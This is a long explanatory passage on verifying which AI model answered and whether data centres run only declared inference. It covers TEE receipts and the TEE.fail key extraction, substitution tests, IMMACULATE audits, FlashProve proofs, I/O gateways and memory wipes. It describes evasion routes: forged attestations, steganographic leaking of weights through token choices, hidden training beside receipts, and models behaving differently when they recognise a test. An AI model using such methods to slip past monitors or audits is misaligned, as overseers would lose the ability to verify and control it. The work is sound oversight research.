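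Such differences can change safety scores substantially. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a task into several model calls. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits up a question and merges the partial answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On the same questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

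Some of this comes from the measurement, because the scaffold often dropped the answer choices from multiple-choice questions. Gringras found that question format alone can shift scores by about 5 to 20 points. This is still a problem for a regulator, because a signed score may reflect the format as much as the model. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

The same applies to quantization. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer test a smaller, quantized version and serve the full one, treating the test result as an approximation of the full model's. Their results support this for toxicity. Out of 500 answers, 10 were toxic with 2-bit weights, 12 with 4-bit and 11 with 8-bit. But the approximation may be poor on other tests. *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a study of the small open model Qwen3-4B, found that quantization affected refusals and deceptive behaviour independently,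 and that the subtler deception test was more sensitive to it.

It is safer to test the exact files and settings that customers will get. If the system prompt is secret, Duddu and He have the owner publish a commitment to it, such as its hash. An auditor could test the model with that prompt and put the same hash in the test record, and customers could then look for the hash in their receipts.

Whether a model passes also depends on how the auditor scores its answers. Many safety tests use a second language model as the judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, with the same judge throughout. A hash of the test program fixes the wording, but somebody has to decide whether that wording was reasonable. Developers can also choose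 which results to show. Trask and colleagues cite a lab that tested 27 private model variants on a public leaderboard and published only the best. In Schnabl and colleagues' procedure, the auditor would notice repeated attempts, but a customer who sees one signed score would not.

The test covers only a sample of possible prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a regulator's mind. Suppose the regulator is unsure whether a model gives harmful answers at a rate p or at half that rate. After n prompts without a harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate become:

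`new odds = old odds × ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n`

With 520 prompts and p at 1%, the odds fall to about 7% of what they were, which is strong evidence. At 0.1% they fall only to 77%, and at 0.001% they hardly change. Halving the odds at 0.001% would take about 139,000 prompts. A signed benchmark can therefore provide strong evidence about common failures, such as rude answers, but almost none about very rare ones, such as detailed help with a weapon, if these are as rare as people hope. Skilled attackers who usually succeed against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts.

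Kaur's calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent. The result applies to real use only if the test prompts resemble customers' prompts and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test. Even then, the score describes a rate, not a particular answer. In the Attestable Audits prototype, 12 of the 500 answers to ToxicChat were toxic. If the same model gave a customer one of those answers, that answer would still come with a valid receipt and a genuine score.

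Finally, the company may serve a different model outside the TEEs. For example, it could run the tested model in TEEs for customers who check receipts, and a fine-tuned, less cautious version on ordinary servers for everyone else. The hash check in Attestable Audits would stop the fine-tuned version from starting in a TEE, but it has no effect on the ordinary servers.

Customers of the other version get no receipts and can only probe the model from outside. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on checking which model is behind a coding service, explains that such probes compare the service with the claimed model in a single configuration. An honest change of settings can therefore look like a substitution, and a model derived from the claimed one can pass for the original. A regulator could require a receipt with every answer and buy some answers as an ordinary customer to see whether the receipts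 arrive. That might expose the other version, but not a fine-tuned one that the company uses only internally.

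## Audits and cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware

Every hardware-backed receipt depends on a secret key inside a processor. The operator isn't supposed to be able to read that key, but in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can sometimes read it. A verifier who doesn't want to rely on the chip can test the service from outside, audit a random sample of its answers, or ask for a mathematical proof of the computation.

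### Attestation keys extracted from server chips

Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech used an attack called *TEE.fail* to recover keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, The Hacker News (2025) reported. In some cases, these included the attestation keys of fully updated machines with trusted status. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Two other attacks had come out weeks earlier. TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. It takes about 15 minutes and affects every Intel processor with TDX since the fourth generation of Xeon server chips, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on TEEs in networks that anyone can join.

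The researchers then forged an Intel quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They demonstrated this on a test instance of BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TEEs. The stolen keys also let an attacker defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without TEE protection.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but both say their TEEs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix. Intel can't repair the memory encryption with a software update, and AMD plans no new firmware. Excluding physical attacks is defensible when a customer rents a server in a large cloud company's building and worries about hackers, but less so when an inspector is checking a company that owns the servers.

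A leaked attestation key undermines the whole chain from the chip to the receipt. Whoever has the key can sign a quote that combines the published measurement of an approved model server with the hash of a receipt-signing key they generated on a laptop. The laptop can then issue receipts for any text with any weight hash, and they will pass all the customer's checks. Tinfoil's root hash and EVOLVE's four flags don't help, since the forger can write those into the quote as well.

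An attestation quote shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, but not that the chip is in the machine that ran the model. Unless the verifier knows which chips to expect where, an operator could extract the key from one server and use it to sign responses from a thousand ordinary ones.

Receipts signed before the key leaked also become doubtful, because a forger can backdate new ones. An auditor could still trust receipts that someone else had stored before the leak, but only if the date of the leak were known. After the software breach at NEAR AI, verifiers could reject the measurement of the vulnerable program. With a leaked key, they would have to reject the key itself, but the operator who extracted it has no reason to report the leak.

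### Testing a service from the outside

A customer can look for signs of a different model in the answers themselves. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the available methods on providers who save money by substituting a smaller or quantized model. It also considers providers who substitute only some of the time, or who recognize an audit and switch back to the real model.

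| Method | What the auditor does | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Trains a program to recognize each model's style | It did no better than guessing when it had to tell a model from its quantized version |
| Identity questions | Asks the model what it is and who developed it | The model gave its family name but not its size or number format, and a system prompt could make it give another name |
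| Model equality testing | Compares many answers statistically with answers from the real model | It did no better than chance when the provider replaced 20% of the answers |
| Benchmarks | Compares test scores with the real model's scores | Quantized models scored almost the same |
| Exact repetition | Runs the same request without random sampling and compares the texts | The texts never matched exactly in 100 prompts |
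| Log probabilities | Compares the probabilities that the model assigned to its words | They vary with hardware and software, and many services don't disclose them |

Some of these methods catch crude substitutions. Earlier work found that text classifiers could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. When the classifiers had to tell a model from its quantized version, accuracy dropped to around 50%. Benchmark scores didn't reliably reveal quantization either. Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of the questions on MMLU correctly, and its 8-bit version 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider that keeps its temperature setting secret can also blame a low score on that setting.

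Model equality testing can miss a dishonest provider and flag an honest one. When a provider replaced 20% of its answers, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, which is how often the researchers had set it to flag an honest provider. Two services honestly running the same model can also differ enough to look suspicious because they use different software.

Log probabilities were the strongest evidence available without trusted hardware. They change noticeably even when a provider only quantizes the model. But the auditor needs a copy of the real model for comparison, so only the developer can audit a closed model this way. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed disclosed no log probabilities, and the others gave them for at most 20 candidate tokens at each position.

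Cai and colleagues therefore favoured TEEs, which don't require anyone to infer the model from its text. On an H100 running a model with 8 billion parameters, they found that the TEE reduced throughput by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial service works. They saw persuading providers to adopt TEEs as the main obstacle. They also acknowledged that TEEs move the trust to the chip maker, about six months before TEE.fail showed how much that could matter.

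### Auditing a few requests at random

TEEs also have a practical drawback. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that GPU protection exists only on certain NVIDIA chips, so services on Google's or Amazon's own chips would need an expensive redesign. Proving every answer cryptographically takes too much computation, but a provider who cheats to save money has to cheat often, so checking a small random sample is enough.

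IMMACULATE works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision model. A commitment is a fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. For each request, the server records the scores from which it picked each token. This takes about 1 KB per token. It sends the customer a commitment to these scores along with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests like any other customer, and reveals that they are an audit only after the answers have arrived.
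4. The server repeats each audited request at full precision, forcing the model to choose the same tokens. It then proves how far the recorded scores are from the full-precision ones.

In the last step, the auditor looks for too many large differences rather than requiring an exact match, because GPUs round slightly differently from one run to the next. With Llama 3 70B, the distance between the two sets of scores exceeded 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% when the server had quantized the model to 8 bits, and 11% when it had used the 8-billion-parameter version.

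A single audit can easily miss a dishonest answer. The method caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from a quantized one. The auditor makes up for this with repetition:

`chance of escaping detection = (1 − α × d)^N`

Here α is the share of requests on which the provider cheats, d is the chance that an audit of such a request catches it, and N is the number of audits. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and d is 1%. Each random audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider. After 3,000 audits, the provider's chance of escaping is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. If the provider uses a smaller model and d is 42%, about 70 audits reduce the chance of escaping to the same level. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on traffic, so a company that answers a billion requests a day needs no more audits than one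 that answers a million.

The calculation assumes that there are no false alarms and that one flagged answer is enough to prove the provider cheated. Guo and colleagues estimate that the method flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers. To be safe, they would allow three flags per 3,000 daily audits. The provider in the example would exceed that limit on about one day in three, and almost certainly within a month. The false-alarm rate is extrapolated from tests on only a few thousand requests, in which the method flagged no honest answers.

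Recording the scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0% on the four models tested. An audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request on a GPU, but so few requests need one that the total overhead stays negligible.

IMMACULATE's prototype relies on trusted hardware, although Guo and colleagues describe the system as working without it. The prototype runs the fourth step in an Intel TDX enclave, so an operator who had extracted that machine's key could forge the results. The design also allows a cryptographic proof in place of the enclave, but this takes much more computation.

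In IMMACULATE, Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't tell auditors from customers. An operator who secretly promotes a bank to one customer in 10,000 doesn't fit these assumptions. Even if an audit always detected such an answer, an auditor would need about 30,000 audits for a 95% chance of finding one. If the operator chose its targets by name and the auditor wasn't among them, no number of audits would expose the promotion.

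### How FlashProve proves an answer

According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype that could attribute a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which the company released on 2 November 2026. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation and reveals nothing about the secret weights.

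Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The process has three stages.

The provider first commits to the weights by encoding them and publishing a fingerprint that all later proofs refer to. This preparation took about 39 minutes for Maverick. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one preparation covers roughly 16 million requests and requires each client to download 6.5 MB.

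Second, the provider answers a request right away and proves the computation later. Separate hardware repeats the computation from a complete record of the request, logs the multiplications, rounding and other operations, and generates a proof that they used the committed weights and led to the given output. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some of its parts for each token, about 17 billion parameters in all. The proof has to cover only those parts and the choice of which parts to activate, which saves a great deal of work.

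Third, the client checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output. It doesn't need the weights or a GPU. If the operator had secretly added an instruction to recommend a bank, a proof for the customer's question alone would normally fail, because the model had received a different input. An honest provider would therefore have to disclose its system prompt, as it would with a hash of the complete text.

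The proof can be short because the client checks only a small part of the record. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system uses hash functions to turn an interactive oracle proof into one that needs no interaction. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover encodes its record so that a single error spreads across much of it, and the verifier inspects a few random positions. To remove the interaction, the prover computes those positions by hashing what it has already committed to, so it can't pick convenient ones. Security then depends mainly on the hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers.

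These are the main figures for Maverick on one H100 with 24 processor cores:

| | |
|---|---|
| Proving speed, in batches of 24 requests | About 110 tokens per second |
| Time per batch | About 223 seconds |
| Time for a single request | About 58 seconds |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times as much |

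The last figure is a comparison with the time an ordinary server needs to read the same text in one pass, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of the technical report. Writing an answer token by token usually takes more GPU time than reading it, so the ratio for a real chat might be lower.

FlashProve is still a large improvement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that only one other system had produced a proof for Maverick before, and that it needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. That proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. The earlier test used a much smaller machine and a different set-up, so the times aren't directly comparable, but few customers would download 93.6 GB to check one answer.

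### Which output tokens one proof covers

In its main test, FlashProve verified 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. Each of the 24 proofs in the batch covered only the first output token after the prompt, and established that the committed model gave that token the highest score. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) also reports one verified token per proof. The figure of 110 tokens per second is higher because it includes every token in each request's 1,024-token window, nearly all of which is prompt.

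A proof of this kind would be of little use to the customer who asked about savings, because if the first token is "You", the operator could write anything after it.

Anthropic also tested proofs that cover every token of the reply, and 孙 reports that these took no measurable extra time. This makes sense because a model reading a text in one pass computes scores for the next token at every position. The proof already covers that computation, so comparing the scores with the rest of the reply adds little work. This version verified about 39 reply tokens per second. A valid proof may cover only part of a reply, so a client should check that it covers the whole reply.

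Even then, the prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which is enough for a short question and answer but not for a long document or most work by agents. FlashProve also works only with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score, whereas commercial services usually pick at random among the likely ones. The model also has to use whole-number arithmetic, so the team converted a public 4-bit version of Maverick to integers. An ordinary server running the usual version may choose a different token when two scores are close. An honest provider could then fail to prove an answer it had given, unless it also served the integer version.

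The proof arrives after the answer, so a customer may act on a false answer before finding out that no valid proof exists. Some actions can't be undone, such as an agent sending someone's password to a stranger.

Claude helped build FlashProve, and the team proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but these proofs don't cover all of the software. There are two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. They agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code describe exactly the same system. The program that generates proofs has no formal guarantees. This matters less for the customer, since a sound verifier rejects false proofs however they were made, but a bug in the proof generator could leak information about the weights.

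FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use it in a commercial service. The tests used Meta's model, so Claude customers still get no proof with their answers.

### A stronger proof of the same claim

FlashProve supports the same kind of provenance claim as a TEE receipt with a weight hash, but with better evidence. An operator who has extracted a chip's attestation key can forge a receipt for any answer, but can't use that key to forge a FlashProve proof. The customer has to trust the hash functions, the proof system and the verifier's code, all of which outsiders can examine without visiting the data centre. As with any weight hash, someone still has to establish that the committed weights are those of the advertised model.

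Proving only a random sample of replies could reduce the computation required. If each proof covered a whole reply, an auditor would no longer depend on a 1% chance of noticing a dishonest answer. If the provider cheated on 10% of requests, and every dishonest answer differed from the committed model's by at least one token, 29 audits would catch the provider with 95% probability. At FlashProve's speed, those audits would take one H100 less than eight minutes. But the provider would have to serve the integer version of the model with greedy decoding, and IMMACULATE was designed to avoid such restrictions.

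A FlashProve proof is less informative than a sound TEE receipt in one respect. It shows that the committed model gives this output, but not that the committed model was running when the customer received it. A provider could answer with a cheaper model and run the committed one afterwards to make the proof, which would succeed whenever both models produced the same text. The customer would lose nothing, because the text is the same, but a regulator couldn't use the proof to find out what the company's chips were doing at a given time.

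Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to check whether a company's hardware is serving approved models and not training stronger ones. But 孙 points out that the proofs show only that the inference took place, and can't rule out that the company was training another model at the same time. If the company that fine-tuned a copy of its model in the next hall replaced its million receipts with a million FlashProve proofs, every proof would be valid and the fine-tuning would still go undetected.

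Another of Anthropic's suggestions has the same gap. Before releasing software, a developer could prove that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in it and found none. At 110 tokens per second, proving that much text would take one H100 about two and a half hours, although the search would have to be split into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens. If the developer ran the search 20 times and one run found a serious flaw, it could prove the other 19 and never mention that one. Customers would have excellent evidence that those 19 searches found nothing, but they couldn't tell from the proofs whether the developer had run any others.

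Better cryptography can't close this gap, because each proof covers only the computation the operator chose to submit. An inspector would need a separate way to account for the rest of the hardware's time, for instance by comparing the declared work with how much the data centre could have computed.

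## A data centre that promises to run only declared inference

The company that promised a regulator it would serve one approved model and stop training it may offer its receipts to an inspector as evidence. States could make similar promises to each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large-scale training but keep current AI applications available. The members wouldn't trust each other, so each would want evidence that the others' data centres were answering prompts and not training new models.

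### Two operators with the same receipts

Take two operators, A and B, who serve the same model to the same customers with the same measured software. On Tuesday, each issues a million valid receipts. A does nothing else that day. B also fine-tunes a copy of the model, and has several ways to do it:

- B can use another machine, which never produces a quote.
- B can start another virtual machine on the same server and give it GPUs that the measured one doesn't use.
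- B can use another time slot. At night, when few customers are awake, it shuts down the measured software, trains on the same GPUs for three hours and then starts the measured software again.

A receipt depends only on one exchange and on the TEE that signed it, and the training affects neither. B can therefore hand over the same receipts as A. Any test based only on receipts must give both operators the same result, however strong the signatures are. FlashProve proofs would have the same problem. The restart at night would reset the numbering of AIR receipts, but honest operators also restart their servers.

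A measurement can rule out some side computations. If the inspector has read the measured software and found no training code, no remote login and no way to load other weights or programs, then that virtual machine wasn't training while that software ran. This assumes the software has no flaw like the one at NEAR AI that let an intruder run other code. The measurement also doesn't cover other servers, or what the same server runs later.

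Even the approved software can contribute to training. The company could ask its own model a million questions and train another model on the answers somewhere else. Each question would be declared inference with a valid receipt. Reinforcement learning makes inference and training even harder to tell apart, because the model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the best ones. Clymer points out in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that making the attempts is inference and accounts for most of the computing work. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a state could deliberately obscure the difference.

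To catch B, the inspector needs to check something that B's training would have changed, such as the computing time left over, the traffic on the cables or the contents of memory.

### How much computing time the receipts explain

The inspector can compare the declared work with what the hardware could have done. Suppose the company has 1,024 GPUs, each of which can do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and its model has 70 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. This gives a ceiling for each GPU:

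`4 × 10^14 / (2 × 70 billion) ≈ 2,860 tokens a second`

If the receipts account for only 1,000 tokens a second per GPU, they leave about 65% of the capacity unexplained. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the computer also has to work out how to change every weight. If the company used all the unexplained capacity for training, it could process:

`0.65 × 1,024 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 / (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 55 billion tokens a day`

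Training a model of this size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, which Clymer gives as the scale of DeepSeek-V3's training, would take about nine months. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take less than half an hour. The unexplained capacity is therefore a much greater concern if the company has promised not to fine-tune its model than if it has only promised not to train a new one.

An inspector can't get the figure of 1,000 tokens a second from the receipts alone, because an AIR receipt contains hashes, not lengths. The inspector also needs the texts or a reliable count of their tokens. The count has to include the prompts, since reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. An operator could also exaggerate its declared work. Many servers store the intermediate results for common prompts, so a receipt for a long prompt may represent very little computation.

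### Honest reasons for idle GPUs

A large unexplained share doesn't prove that anyone cheated. To write one token, a GPU has to read all the weights from its memory. If the weights take up 70 GB and the GPU reads 3.5 terabytes a second, it can read them 50 times a second, so one customer would get at most 50 tokens a second. The GPU would then use less than 2% of its arithmetic capacity. Servers therefore answer many customers at once, producing a token for each every time they read the weights. With 20 customers, this GPU would write 1,000 tokens a second, the number in the example, without any secret work.

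Data centres also have GPUs that they can't easily use. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) cites a study of 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba over six months. Some were idle because they were scattered across different machines, lacked processors to go with them or were in the wrong part of the network. Alibaba also kept some in reserve for safety, and only 68% of its GPUs were allocated to jobs. A system called SpotGPU raised this to 93%.

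Clymer proposes a more precise comparison than one with a theoretical ceiling. The inspector reruns a sample of the declared requests, measures how much GPU time or memory they need, and compares the total with what the servers have. This takes the slow memory into account. Clymer wants the declared work to explain more than 95% of the capacity, a level Alibaba's data centres wouldn't have reached even with SpotGPU. In the example, the remaining 5% would still be enough to train on about 4 billion tokens a day.

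An honest operator with idle GPUs could switch them off. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes this as the simple approach, because inspectors can visit a large data centre and see whether its GPUs are running. Alternatively, the operator could keep them busy with work that the inspector can check. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether the timing and memory use of four kinds of task, including large matrix multiplications, reveal how busy a GPU is without relying on its firmware. It doesn't propose a full inspection procedure. Filling idle time this way would also waste a lot of electricity.

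### Counting the chips and attesting every machine

The calculation also depends on the number of GPUs. If the company has 1,100 and declares 1,024, the calculation leaves out the other 76. The proposed international agreement therefore relies on tracking AI chips, which are easier to track than most computer parts because they are expensive and specialized. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of one H100 at $40,000 and explains that hundreds of smaller chips are a poor substitute because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly.

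With a complete list of chips, the inspector could require attestation from each one and match the signing keys to the list. If every machine also had to answer a fresh nonce once a minute, B could no longer train for three hours at night without leaving a gap in the answers. B could blame one gap on a power cut, but it would need a convincing explanation for nightly gaps.

This would be fairly good evidence from a company that can't break into its own chips. It is much weaker from a state, which could extract attestation keys with an attack like *TEE.fail*. Ansari reviews twenty ways to govern AI after training and rates none as adequate against a state-level deployer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current confidential computing is also typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

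*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It is about agreements between rival states, and it doesn't rely on TEEs because Cankaya doubts that either side would trust a commercial chip maker to resist foreign governments, or even its own. Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip without adding circuits, by changing only how its silicon was treated during manufacture. Such changes are nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

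New hardware might solve part of the problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to AI chips. The operator declares each computation and data transfer, and the processor checks the declaration by recomputing a random part of the results. This would cover everything a chip does, not only the exchanges for which somebody requests a receipt. But it wouldn't cover the GPUs that companies already own, and Cankaya notes that new AI hardware takes years to arrive.

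### Recording everything that goes in and out

Inspectors could also leave the chips alone and monitor the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway device for all the links between a data centre and the outside world. It works like this:

1. The device hashes all the data that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the data.
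2. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure computing facility.
3. The facility repeats the declared computation, for example by running the approved model on the same prompt, and checks that the result matches what left the building.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A piece of fused glass fibre splits the light carrying the hashes out of the device, so that the operator gets a copy. The operator can then check that the inspector receives the correct hashes and nothing else.

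This method would distinguish A from B in many cases. If B sent its fine-tuned weights out of the building, they wouldn't match any declared answer. If B used the new model to answer customers, its answers wouldn't match those of the approved model. But the method doesn't detect training whose results stay inside, so it supports the claim that hardly any results of secret work got out, which is weaker than exclusivity.

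As with IMMACULATE's audits, the inspector needs only a small random sample, however large the data centre is. With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of its records. But the company in the example declares about 88 billion tokens a day, so 0.1% would be 88 million tokens. Sampling also tests only recorded data. The gateway makes the record complete, provided guards and sensors ensure that data has no other way out, such as a hidden radio or signals on the power line.

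### Recomputing the answers exactly

Recomputation works best if an honest operator's answer comes out the same every time. EigenAI's hashes matched only on the same type of GPU, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) correctly predicts the exact outputs of four NVIDIA GPUs, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100. Cankaya explains that the inspector's computer can be a different type from the operator's, but it has to add up numbers in the same order as the operator's GPU did. For this, the operator has to disclose the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among GPUs, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single number. The software for this kind of recomputation is still an unoptimized demonstration.

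If the inspector can't get exact matches, it can accept small deviations. *DiFR* (2025) fixes the random seed for choosing words and compares the answer with one from a trusted copy of the model. The provider does no extra computation, but the tolerance gives a dishonest operator some room to hide messages in its answers. Where several words are almost equally likely, the operator can pick the one that encodes the next bit.

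Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can get through in this way. At 2,000 tokens a second on each of 200,000 GPUs, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer. Under the same assumption, the company with 1,024 GPUs could leak about 100 kilobits a second. Leaking its whole 70 GB model would take two months, but a 100 MB adapter, which is often all that fine-tuning produces, would take about two hours.

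The leak comes to about half a percent of the information that the tokens could carry. Clymer thinks recomputation would have to bring the figure below 0.01% to slow training substantially, so the estimated leak is about 50 times too large. Exact recomputation could bring it close to zero. The gateway also doesn't limit what can be hidden in incoming prompts, which could carry training data or new weights. Nobody had built such a gateway when the paper appeared. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built similar filters that work at that speed, however.

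A mismatch could also come from a random memory error or a bug in the inspector's software, so it doesn't prove cheating. The checks won't deter cheating if operators can blame every mismatch on a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya suggests testing the system to learn how often accidental faults occur and agreeing beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

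### Slowing the connections

Limiting connection speeds requires less information from the operator. When a large model trains on many racks of GPUs, the racks constantly exchange large updates, while racks that answer prompts exchange mostly text. Clymer proposes removing the fast cables between racks, which carry around 400 gigabytes a second, and limiting each rack to about 100 kilobytes a second. At this speed, sending a 10 GB update would take more than a day. Clymer expects that governments could install such limits securely with a year's notice.

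Scher and Thiergart also find such limits promising but warn of many drawbacks. One is that the limits depend on how developers currently train models, and developers already know ways to train with much less communication. A limit on communication between racks also doesn't prevent training inside one rack, where a 70-billion-parameter model fits easily. B could still fine-tune its model, though it couldn't use all 1,024 GPUs together efficiently.

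*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking a more basic difference between inference and training, which is how much data and computation each output depends on. An answer depends only on fixed weights, a little text and limited computation, while a step in a large training run also depends on the results of all earlier steps, which can take up terabytes. If the operator can show that each output depends only on small inputs and little computation, the inspector can rule out a frontier training run without learning what the model is. The argument is meant to hold even for training methods designed to evade the check, but it doesn't extend to small fine-tuning jobs.

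### Filling the memory

B has to keep its fine-tuned copy somewhere. An inspector can make the operator fill the memory with random-looking data, which leaves no room for the copy. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an engineering company's tests of this idea.

The operator stops serving the model and starts a minimal operating system. The inspector sends a random starting value, from which the machine computes a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones, until they fill the memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is long enough to look up a stored hash but too short to recompute a missing one. Recomputing takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor in the test managed about 40,900 in a millisecond. A machine that has discarded some hashes to make room for a model therefore can't supply them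 in time. Afterwards, the operator reloads the approved model.

In a first test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the program filled more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. Amodo Design then measured its speed on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It estimated from this that the program would take 43 minutes on one tray of a GB200 system, a newer NVIDIA computer with several GPUs, if the tray had no disks. With 15 terabytes of disks, it could take more than 24 hours. The disk in the test was advertised at 4,000 MB a second but averaged only about 160 MB a second when the program filled it completely.

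These times are too long for Clymer's proposal. If a rack can receive only 100 kilobytes a second, smuggling in a new 3 GB model takes about eight hours. Clymer would wipe the memory every few minutes so that the upload could never finish, but a wipe that takes 43 minutes can't be done that often. Wiping once a day would take up about 3% of the service time and leave B 23 hours to upload the model and use it. Wiping every eight hours would take up about 9% and would be only just often enough to stop the upload from finishing.

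All the machines also have to fill their memory at the same time, or B could move its model from one to another. Some memory will always be left over for the operating system and drivers. Amodo Design thinks this can be less than 1 GiB, but hasn't yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches. Clymer calculates that the inspector would have to account for all but 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 GPUs to rule out a hidden 1 GB model, and suspects that this may be impractical.

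### What receipts could add to such a system

Receipts would be most useful as the operator's declaration. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verified claims covering all or nearly all the significant work in a data centre can also support the claim that no significant unverified work took place there. In the example, the inspector would need to know that the building contains exactly 1,024 GPUs. The gateway would have to record all outgoing traffic, and the sampled receipts would have to match both the recorded traffic and the recomputed answers. If the receipts also accounted for 96% of the available GPU time, the inspector could reasonably conclude that there had been no large training run.

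The receipts give the inspector a signed list of the declared work, with a weight hash for each exchange. The inspector can add up the work and choose entries to recompute, and the company can't rewrite the list afterwards without detection. But the evidence that the list is complete comes from the chip count, the gateway and the GPU time.

How much the signatures add depends on whom the inspector trusts. In Cankaya's design for rival states, the operator provides an ordinary list that matches its computations to the recorded traffic. The inspector already holds hashes of this traffic, so the operator can't change the data later, and a TEE's signature would add little. A national regulator that trusts the chip maker could benefit more, because it could accept most receipts based on their signatures and recompute only a few. It might also not need the elaborate facility that two hostile states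 would have to build.

### Cost, secrecy and hidden sites

Cankaya thinks that governments and companies will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. The gateway may be affordable, because Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to require relatively cheap parts and cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The cost of guarding the buildings, storing the traffic and interrupting the service for memory wipes is harder to predict.

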